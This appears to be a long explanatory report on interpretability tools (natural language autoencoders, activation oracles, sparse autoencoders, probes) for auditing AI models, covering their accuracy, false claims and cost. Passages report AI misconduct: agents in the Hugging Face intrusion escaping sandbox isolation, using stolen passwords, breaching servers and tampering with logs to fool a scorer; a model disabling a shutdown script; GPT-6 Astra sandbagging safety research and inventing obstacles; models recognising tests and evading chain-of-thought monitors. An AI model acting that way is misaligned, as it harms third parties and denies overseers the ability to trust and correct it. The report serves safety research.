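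The researchers automated this kind of investigation. Claude Opus 4.6 read Gemma's responses to several thousand prompts, most of them from real users, and picked out behaviour that seemed unexpected. For each case, it tried 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and sampled 30 new responses to each edited version. The researchers then collected claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible too, because they involved edits that Opus had chosen to try.

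A second model, the predictor, received the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of the tools up to five times. The researchers scored it by AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the scores were:

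| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE. To find a setting where the tools helped, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings. Giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts did not help either.

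### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. Opus correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25% because the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't.

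In another case the NLA misled Opus. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default value for a different tool. Opus thought this fairly likely from the transcript. But the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of the name itself.

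The gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. When the NLA changed Opus's prediction, Opus usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

A likely reason is that the descriptions mention the parts of a cause without connecting them. The NLA's descriptions included the causal link for three of the 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit changed the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they mostly repeated information already in the transcript. Adding them to Opus's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

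Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge one large limitation of the study. Anyone who can run the target model can find the result of the edit by making it, without a tool to predict it. The test is a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour. Failing the test is a bad sign for those questions, but the tools might still do better on them.

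The researchers also barred the predictor from changing the target's activations, since that comes close to running the experiment. But much of the best evidence from audits came from such changes, including the one that made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often. The negative result therefore applies to reading activations and provides little evidence about steering them.

NLAs did help in auditing games, plausibly because a model with an implanted secret represents something that appears nowhere in the prompt, which an auditor can spot as out of place. In the randomNum case, by contrast, the text already contained everything that mattered. Real problems could be of either kind. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, the NLA's early mentions of Russian had no source in the text, so that case is more like an auditing game.

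### Guessing the cause without a tool

Supporters of activation explainers mostly recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which may not require predicting the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use as well. They took four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA, including the reply in Russian and the calculator result that the model overrode without saying so. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the NLA research came out, and asked for their five best guesses about the cause.

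In at least 6 of 10 attempts at each case, each model's first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested. For the calculator, it was the first guess every time. The models did less well on the reply in Russian, where Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 did so in only 3.

This undercuts the claim that auditors need an NLA to think of an explanation. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included, and someone had to notice the behaviour first. Karvonen and colleagues still see a use for explainers in scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions. Once a behaviour has been spotted, they expect a leading model to guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 tries, so the harder job is picking the right guess.

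Changing the prompt is a good way to find out why a model made a choice, even when the model's own account is wrong. With its written reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 for a short story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30. The chain of thought would have misled a reader who trusted it, but no one has shown that an activation tool would have done better. A full investigation of this sort cost about $2 in fees for the Claude models that ran it.

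### Trials of activation oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reported a similar conclusion about oracles from an earlier trial. It describes several experiments designed so that an oracle could not succeed just by recovering nearby text.

In one test, Qwen3-32B received puzzles with and without a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers looked for neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning both times, such as "That means we only need to". Because the words were identical, the oracle could detect a missing fact only from the activations. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 comparisons and never correctly identified the missing information. However, Qwen may not have noticed the gap, in which case its activations would have contained no sign of it.

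Another experiment used about 2,300 points at which Qwen abandoned a line of reasoning. The oracle's task was to explain each change from the activations of a few tokens around it. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. This is a gain over using the text alone, but a small one for an auditor who also has to read the other 95% of the answers.

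The oracle did best when the text contained no visible clues. For example, when the researchers steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change but a language model reading the output did not.

Bauer and colleagues later improved the oracles' training and found that some of the poor results came from how researchers had used them. An oracle is much better at explaining why a model changes course if it receives activations from dozens of tokens instead of one. With 50 tokens, the original oracle beat Qwen3-8B reading the full text, though Qwen3-8B is a much weaker reader than the models that developers use for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to choose tasks that are hard for a reader who has only the text. If such a reader could match oracles on every task, they write, oracles would still be useful for studying what an activation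 contains but would add nothing to monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders were reassessed in a similar way earlier. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* why it had given them lower priority after working on them for much of 2024.

The team had mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations from a small number of features, but these scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. Classifiers built from SAE features generally coped no better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, although the researchers had expected them to because their parts were easier to understand. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were better at finding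 things nobody had thought to look for, such as a representation of whether the model knows any facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that a researcher who already knows what to study will usually do better to build a dataset for it than to use an SAE.

It now recommends trying the simplest method first, which is often reading what the model wrote. While solving maths problems in a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied.

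The team's other main example, by contrast, shows a limit of relying on transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, a figure they could not have found by reading transcripts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws the narrower lesson that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

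Researchers have since partly followed this advice. Google used simple probes for Gemini, while Anthropic kept looking for open-ended tools and produced the NLA.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known argument for reading transcripts comes from an incident in which a transcript monitor was not running. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found that they could use a service for installing software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and they went looking for the answers. On 10 July one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and shared them, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise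 an alarm until 19 July.

The agents had written down much of what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while others called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Some tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the evaluation's scorer. Goodfire cites these attempts as part of its case for probes, but OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were explicit about them in their chains of thought, and that none of the tampering OpenAI observed altered the tool records its monitors read.

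Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research also studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says the system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But that system came later, and OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

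Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that spotting trouble in one transcript differs from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to probes. People also have to act on the alarm. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

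OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the training or evaluation.

### When models write down less

All of this depends on models continuing to write down what matters, and the newest ones do so less reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety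 restrictions overall. Even so, OpenAI writes in the system card that the results show the importance of auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought.

Tomek Korbak, who was working on safety at OpenAI when Astra came out, told Transformer that monitorability was central to the company's strategy against misalignment and "has no good substitute now". OpenAI says the fall in monitorability has little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token, so it can do more work without writing anything. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt about OpenAI's claim. Claude Mythos 5.2 raises a related concern. Lindsey reported that it can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

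The Hugging Face agents wrote a great deal because they worked for days and had to coordinate, but a model that simply does a job badly may need to write almost nothing about it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing this. Staff had noticed it dropping working solutions and making up obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's underperformance.

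This is the clearest failure so far of monitors that read what a model writes. But OpenAI established the problem from behaviour, by comparing Astra's results on similar tasks under two descriptions. That method works only on averages. Most attempts failed under either description, so the comparison can't show whether the model was holding back in any particular session. A tool that reads Astra's activations might show this, if Astra represents that it is doing poor work on purpose.

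Nobody has published evidence that activation tools can catch a deployed model deliberately underperforming, or that they would have caught the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion earlier. Goodfire cites the intrusion in support of its probes, but it tested them only on other models. The closest evidence on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In its early experiments, deception probes did well, while a language model reading the transcripts did worse as the tasks got harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

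OpenAI could run the missing test because it has Astra's activations and a set of matched tasks on which the model behaves differently. It could give a strong reader the transcripts of individual sessions, with and without the output of a probe or an explainer, and measure whether that output helped the reader tell which sessions came from the safety tasks. The researchers would have to remove every mention of safety from what the reader and the tool receive. Otherwise, both could identify those sessions from the task description without detecting any difference in effort.

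## How far an explanation can be trusted

Suppose an explainer, given GPT-6 Astra's activations from one of those safety tasks, produced the sentence "The model is holding back on purpose." An investigator would have to decide whether to believe this sentence, which could be wrong for two reasons.

If an explainer describes an activation as a deliberate plan to do poor work on safety research, the description could be a hallucination, a false claim that the explainer made up. It could also be overreach, where the activation might contain something about poor work or safety research, but the explainer, or the investigator reading its output, added the idea of a deliberate plan. Comparing a description with the transcript exposes many hallucinations but rarely exposes overreach, because a transcript is seldom enough to determine what a model intended.

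### One description, claim by claim

Bazzani and Mossing print a complete description from their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B. Qwen had read a notice about a university event. In the part that the researchers reproduce, a winner gets Cornell gift cards, students who have finished three years of Korean courses receive recognition, and the last sentence breaks off where the Korean Language Program "would like to raise awareness of" something. The description of the activation at that point makes at least eight claims:

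| Claim in the description | Comparison with the notice |
|---|---|
| The text promotes Korean language study at an American university | Right |
| A student organisation at UC Berkeley is involved | Wrong, since the gift cards point to Cornell |
| The Korean language club is at Loyola Chicago | Wrong, and hard to square with Berkeley |
| The events are Korean cultural lunches | No support |
| They should attract Korean students from China | No support |
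| The text contains "We hope this event raises awareness of" | Misquoted, but close in meaning |
| The text ends with "awareness of" | Right |
| The next words will concern Korean culture, language learning or international students | The notice can't settle this |

An auditor who had only this description would know the notice's subject, purpose and last words, but would have the wrong city for the event. The claim about the next words is about Qwen rather than the notice, but researchers can still test it by letting Qwen continue the text a few times. If the description had also included a claim that Qwen found the notice insincere, researchers could not have determined from the notice or the continuations whether that was true.

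Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar mistakes when they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records. The NLA's output identified the topic correctly but also named a source that the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. These are the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, so they would be a good guess for anyone who knew only the topic.

### How often the claims are false

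To measure this, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare each one with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, Haiku accepted 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. This supports the advice to read for themes, although about a third of the claims about themes were also wrong. Haiku itself made some mistakes.

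Repetition is another sign that a claim is true. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Checking for repetition helps to catch random errors but not systematic ones. After its warm start, the NLA in the Carthage experiment put the same absurd sentence in every description, so an auditor who trusted repetition would have believed it.

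Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. On individual texts, the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

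The rate of false claims from the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more. The results were worse for smaller models. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of true claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open-weight models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common in all three.

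They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the checkable claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. These studies each used their own judge and texts, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but in every study an auditor would have needed to check a specific detail before relying on it.

All these rates are for claims about the input text. Researchers have no comparable rate for claims about a model's reasoning, because they usually have no correct answer to check those claims against. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the measured error rate as the minimum error rate for claims nobody can check. They concede that nothing guarantees the two rates are related, so this is a cautious rule of thumb rather than an estimate.

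Activation oracles also produce false explanations, and in more confident language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about an assistant's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it generated an unrelated theory about brand names, in which users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Rephrasing a question could also shift the scores by ten points, perhaps because wording such as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" supplies a motive that the oracle can simply confirm.

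*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests whose answers are easy to check. An oracle asked to predict the target model's answer to an arithmetic problem made up numbers regardless of the problem. When asked whether the target was about to output A or B, it scored an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### What a good reconstruction shows

An NLA's reconstructor tries to rebuild an activation from its description, but a successful reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is accurate.

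Šekrst and Geld explain how a description of an activation could score well even if part of it is wrong. They imagine an activation that occurs at words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with a description that lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation, while the rest of the description is about what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the words, anyone could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score.

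The deletion results fit this account. A true claim about a text will usually point closer to the right activation than a related false claim, and an unrelated claim will usually point furthest away. The reconstructor would produce the observed order even if it responded only to closeness and not to truth. The experiment covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims about purpose.

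Šekrst and Geld ran no experiment, and their example assumes that the stated purpose adds nothing to the reconstruction. They acknowledge that this isn't always true. When researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that every claim is true, but it doesn't show how often a claim has no effect on the score.

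Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The method begins with a score for the whole description z:

r(z) = (cos(AR(z), h) − f) / (1 − f)

The cosine measures how closely the rebuilt activation AR(z) points in the same direction as the real one, h. The constant f is the average cosine when the rebuilt activation is paired with the wrong activation, so r is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. A language model then changes one claim c in the description to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone, and Dingeto computes how far the score falls:

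Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

For example, one could change "UC Berkeley" to another university in the description of the Korean notice. If the score barely changes, the reconstruction didn't depend on which university the description named. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2% with the loosest threshold, 2.1% with the middle one and 1.6% with the strictest). These figures are lower bounds, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation did contain the topic, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives a very rough corrected share of only about 7.5%.

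The test also depends heavily on clean edits. One language model made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of claims counted as grounded about sevenfold. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

What the reconstructor does rely on becomes clearer when the whole description changes:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
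|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score stays high when the description is reworded but falls when the subject matter is lost. So it mostly reflects the gist, and a description can get the gist right and most of the details wrong. Even a grounded claim can be false. In some of Dingeto's toy experiments, the reconstruction depended on false details because the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code.

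This also explains how descriptions full of false claims can be useful. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only an NLA's description and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the four released NLAs, the model chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time.

A harder test used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". When the question is, for example, who lent the book, a good description of the text should make the right answer more likely than the description of the other text does. This difference grew during training, but false claims and badly written passages also increased. Most of the growth came from the other text's description becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right description over having none grew much less.

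Lek and colleagues also identified useful information that the usual reward ignores. They scale every activation h and every reconstruction u to length 1, which makes the squared error 2 − 2h · u. Several activations may fit the same description, and if their average is μ, the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the best possible error is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is still (0, 0). The best possible error is therefore still 2, and the verbalizer would gain nothing by including the word.

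### When the explainer adds something

A linear probe has little room to invent details, but a verbalizer can combine facts that the target model represented separately, as in the example of the Irish user, or fill a gap with details that usually go with the theme. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to a particular claim.

Dingeto's results suggest that the activation a verbalizer reads often lacks specific details, leaving the verbalizer to fill them in. Linear probes trained on single activations recovered specific facts about the input only 6% of the time after a correction for guessing, compared with 18% for the gist. Dingeto also checked 316 false claims for which the right answer was a single token. That token was among the logit lens's top 50 for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA read, and for 10% at the last layer tested.

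A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, since the activation may store it in a form the probe can't read. Still, it is most likely that the activation contained the theme but not the name or number, and that the verbalizer supplied a plausible one. Many hallucinated details may therefore begin with the verbalizer adding specifics that the activation doesn't contain. Better training can't recover those missing specifics, but it could teach the verbalizer to leave them out.

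The warm start also affects what an NLA's descriptions look like. Anthropic's prompt for the summaries listed kinds of features Claude might mention, from grammar to the momentum of an argument, and required the last feature in each summary to describe the very end of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

The description of the Korean notice has the same form. Its last part starts with "Final token" and then describes what the model is "expecting". For the warm start, Bazzani and Mossing asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the features most useful in predicting the next token, so the NLA would probably use words like "expecting" for almost any text. An auditor shouldn't treat the word as evidence of what was happening inside Qwen.

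Later training removes some of these influences. In another version of the Carthage experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries through metaphors, which should have been harder to remove than one fixed sentence. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. But the metaphors took up space without helping the reconstructor. A habit of describing activations as thoughts or expectations could survive if the same sentences also carry information that the reconstructor uses.

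Anthropic tried to limit the problem by using mostly ordinary text, rather than conversations with an assistant, for the warm start, so that Claude would have less reason to speculate about an assistant's motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not carefully study how well this worked.

### When the analyst adds something

Even an accurate description of an activation can mislead an analyst who infers too much from it. A concept can appear in an activation because it was in the recent input, because it is about to appear in the output, or because it is an option the model represents but will not choose. An analyst can easily mistake any of these for a belief, an intention or a cause.

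Evaluation awareness is the clearest case of a model's supposed belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent only how artificial a prompt looks. It is safer to conclude that the model represents features typical of tests than that it believes it is being tested, and the safer conclusion is often enough for a developer who wants to make a test more realistic.

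When inferring a model's intentions, the timing of a concept can matter more than its presence. In the rigged calculator case, an analyst who searched the NLA's descriptions for mentions of deception without checking where they appeared could have reported that the model planned to lie.

Causes are even harder to establish from an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood reports that NLAs can describe an influence on a model without showing whether it changed the outcome. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's results with misleading hints, since a model can represent a hint and still reach its answer in another way.

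Fluent writing makes all these mistakes more likely. Šekrst and Geld compare NLAs with a 2005 psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

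An auditor reading an NLA usually has no such record. Šekrst and Geld also object to Anthropic's announcement describing NLAs as a method for "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper is worded more carefully, but a regulator who has read only the announcement might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of incriminating descriptions as proof of innocence.

### Matching the check to the mistake

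Each of the usual checks can catch some of these mistakes and not others:

| Possible mistake | Useful check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The description is wrong about the text | Compare it with the text | Whether its claims about the model are true |
| The explainer added something the activation lacks | Train a probe for it on the same layer | Whether the activation stores it in a form the probe can't read |
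| The concept is present but doesn't affect the behaviour | Steer the activation and watch the behaviour | Whether the state is a belief, a record of instructions or something else |
| The analyst has misread what the concept means | Edit the prompt so that rival readings predict different results | Readings that nobody thought of |
| The analyst has the wrong origin for a behaviour | Search the training data, then retrain without the suspected examples | What the model represented in one particular session |

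An older experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 is an example of a good check. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". Researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This test could have exposed a false explanation, whereas a reconstruction score can stay high even when the explanation is false.

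Šekrst and Geld propose using the method from the rabbit and mouse experiment to test individual claims in an NLA's description. If editing a claim leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the activation does change, the auditor can steer the target model and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

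Steering doesn't suit every question, so an auditor might instead test the evaluation-awareness claim by rewriting a real customer's task as a benchmark question and a benchmark question as a customer's request. If the NLA's mentions of testing depended on the format rather than on whether the prompt was really a test, they would be weak evidence that the model had worked out its actual situation. Anthropic's study rewrote only the test prompts, so it couldn't fully determine whether the model was recognizing a test or just responding to the format.

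Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are least available where developers most need them. Researchers can confirm why a model replied in Russian, but when a production model has a hidden objective, they have no known answer to check an explanation against. This is a serious problem for claims about what a model believes or wants. It matters less for claims about causes, because researchers can test those by steering the model, without knowing the answer in advance. In the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, suppressing the model's representations of a fictional test changed its behaviour, a result that is useful however those representations are labelled.

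### Attempts to reduce false claims

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished their 500 training steps and trained them for 50 more with an additional reward. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the text and four continuations sampled from Qwen, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward was

reconstruction reward + β(s − 5) / 4

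with β = 0.0213, chosen so that the accuracy score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Specific and correct claims earned the most, while vague ones earned almost nothing. Claims about the model's inner state earned nothing and cost nothing, because Opus could not check them.

The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, and most other test scores held up. But steering sensitivity, which measures how often the NLA mentions a concept that researchers have injected into the activations, fell. The extra training may have taught the NLA to avoid claims the text doesn't support, and an injected concept has no source in the text. If so, that would be worrying for auditors, who use an NLA largely to find things the text doesn't show.

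The researchers had first tried penalising false claims throughout training. The NLA made fewer of them, but mainly by becoming vaguer. Its description of the Korean notice no longer mentioned Berkeley or Loyola, and began "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". That description is hard to fault but would be little help to an auditor. With only 50 steps of the accuracy reward, the vagueness score rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

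Lek and colleagues avoid using the text in the reward, because doing so could steer descriptions away from information that only the activation contains. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor instead receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must identify the noise in that copy.

In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in the researchers' illustration, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about equally plausible, so the best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1). The best estimate then moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008, so the word now raises the reward substantially, though it added nothing under the old reward.

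The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and x_λ is the noisy copy of the activation. λ, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, runs from −8 (nearly all noise) to 8 (nearly all signal). Intermediate levels matter most, because the reconstructor can recover the activation from an almost clean copy regardless of the description.

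The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same researchers trained:

| Target model | False or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text, but slightly worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a user. The improvement is real, but most checkable claims are still false or unsupported. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the new reward, like the previous one, doesn't check whether claims are true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to the new reward alone, because there were also differences in how they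 ran the models.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, and both failed. The training score rose because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the score counted. A separate audit of individual claims found no improvement.

Dingeto therefore trained the target model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target model during its training and makes the model keep chosen facts readable at one layer:

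total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the readable facts matter. Afterwards, Dingeto discards these classifiers and trains new probes to check that any probe can read the information, not just the original ones. In an experiment with Pythia-160M, a very small open-weight model, the facts were whether each of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. New probes detected them with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without RECAP. With a well-designed classifier loss, any decline in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero, but the decline became noticeable with 512 words.

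A new verbalizer trained on the RECAP model was correct on 44% of the words it mentioned, compared with 6% for the ordinary model, but most of its claims were still false. The probes were much more reliable and could also detect the verbalizer's mistakes, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

Dingeto tampered with the description by replacing true words with false ones, choosing those that would lower the reconstruction score least. This avoided about 87% of the drop that a random false word would have caused, so anyone relying on the score would probably have missed the change. The probes on the RECAP model still detected the false words, with an AUROC of 0.95, while those on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

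RECAP's main drawback for an auditor is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance. It gave no advantage on words outside the chosen list. Developers also can't add it to a finished model without further training, and they have to maintain it, because 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the classifiers removed most of the benefit. Applying the classifier loss at every tenth step preserved much of that benefit.

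RECAP also can't show that a model uses the facts that remain readable in its activations. When Dingeto altered the activations that held those facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. So even if a probe confirms that an explainer correctly reported what an activation contains, an analyst could still be wrong to conclude that this content caused the model's behaviour.

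## What it costs to train a tool for each model and run it at scale

Even an activation explainer that never made a false claim would be too expensive to run on everything a popular model reads and writes. A developer has to train a tool for the target model, run it, and deal with the alarms it raises. Cheaper computing would lower the cost of training and running the tool, but would help much less with the alarms.

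### Training a tool for one model

Training an NLA means training two copies of the target model, one of them truncated. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning phase raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (processors widely used for AI). That is 576 GPU-hours, not including the warm start.

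Much of this work is writing descriptions. When Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer for the smaller Qwen3-8B, each of the 500 training steps used 256 activations, and the verbalizer wrote eight descriptions of each. One run therefore produced about a million descriptions of up to 150 tokens. For the warm start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote summaries at five points in each of 100,000 documents. Claude worked from the text alone, so a developer could probably reuse these half a million summaries for the next model, but a new verbalizer would still have to write its own million descriptions.

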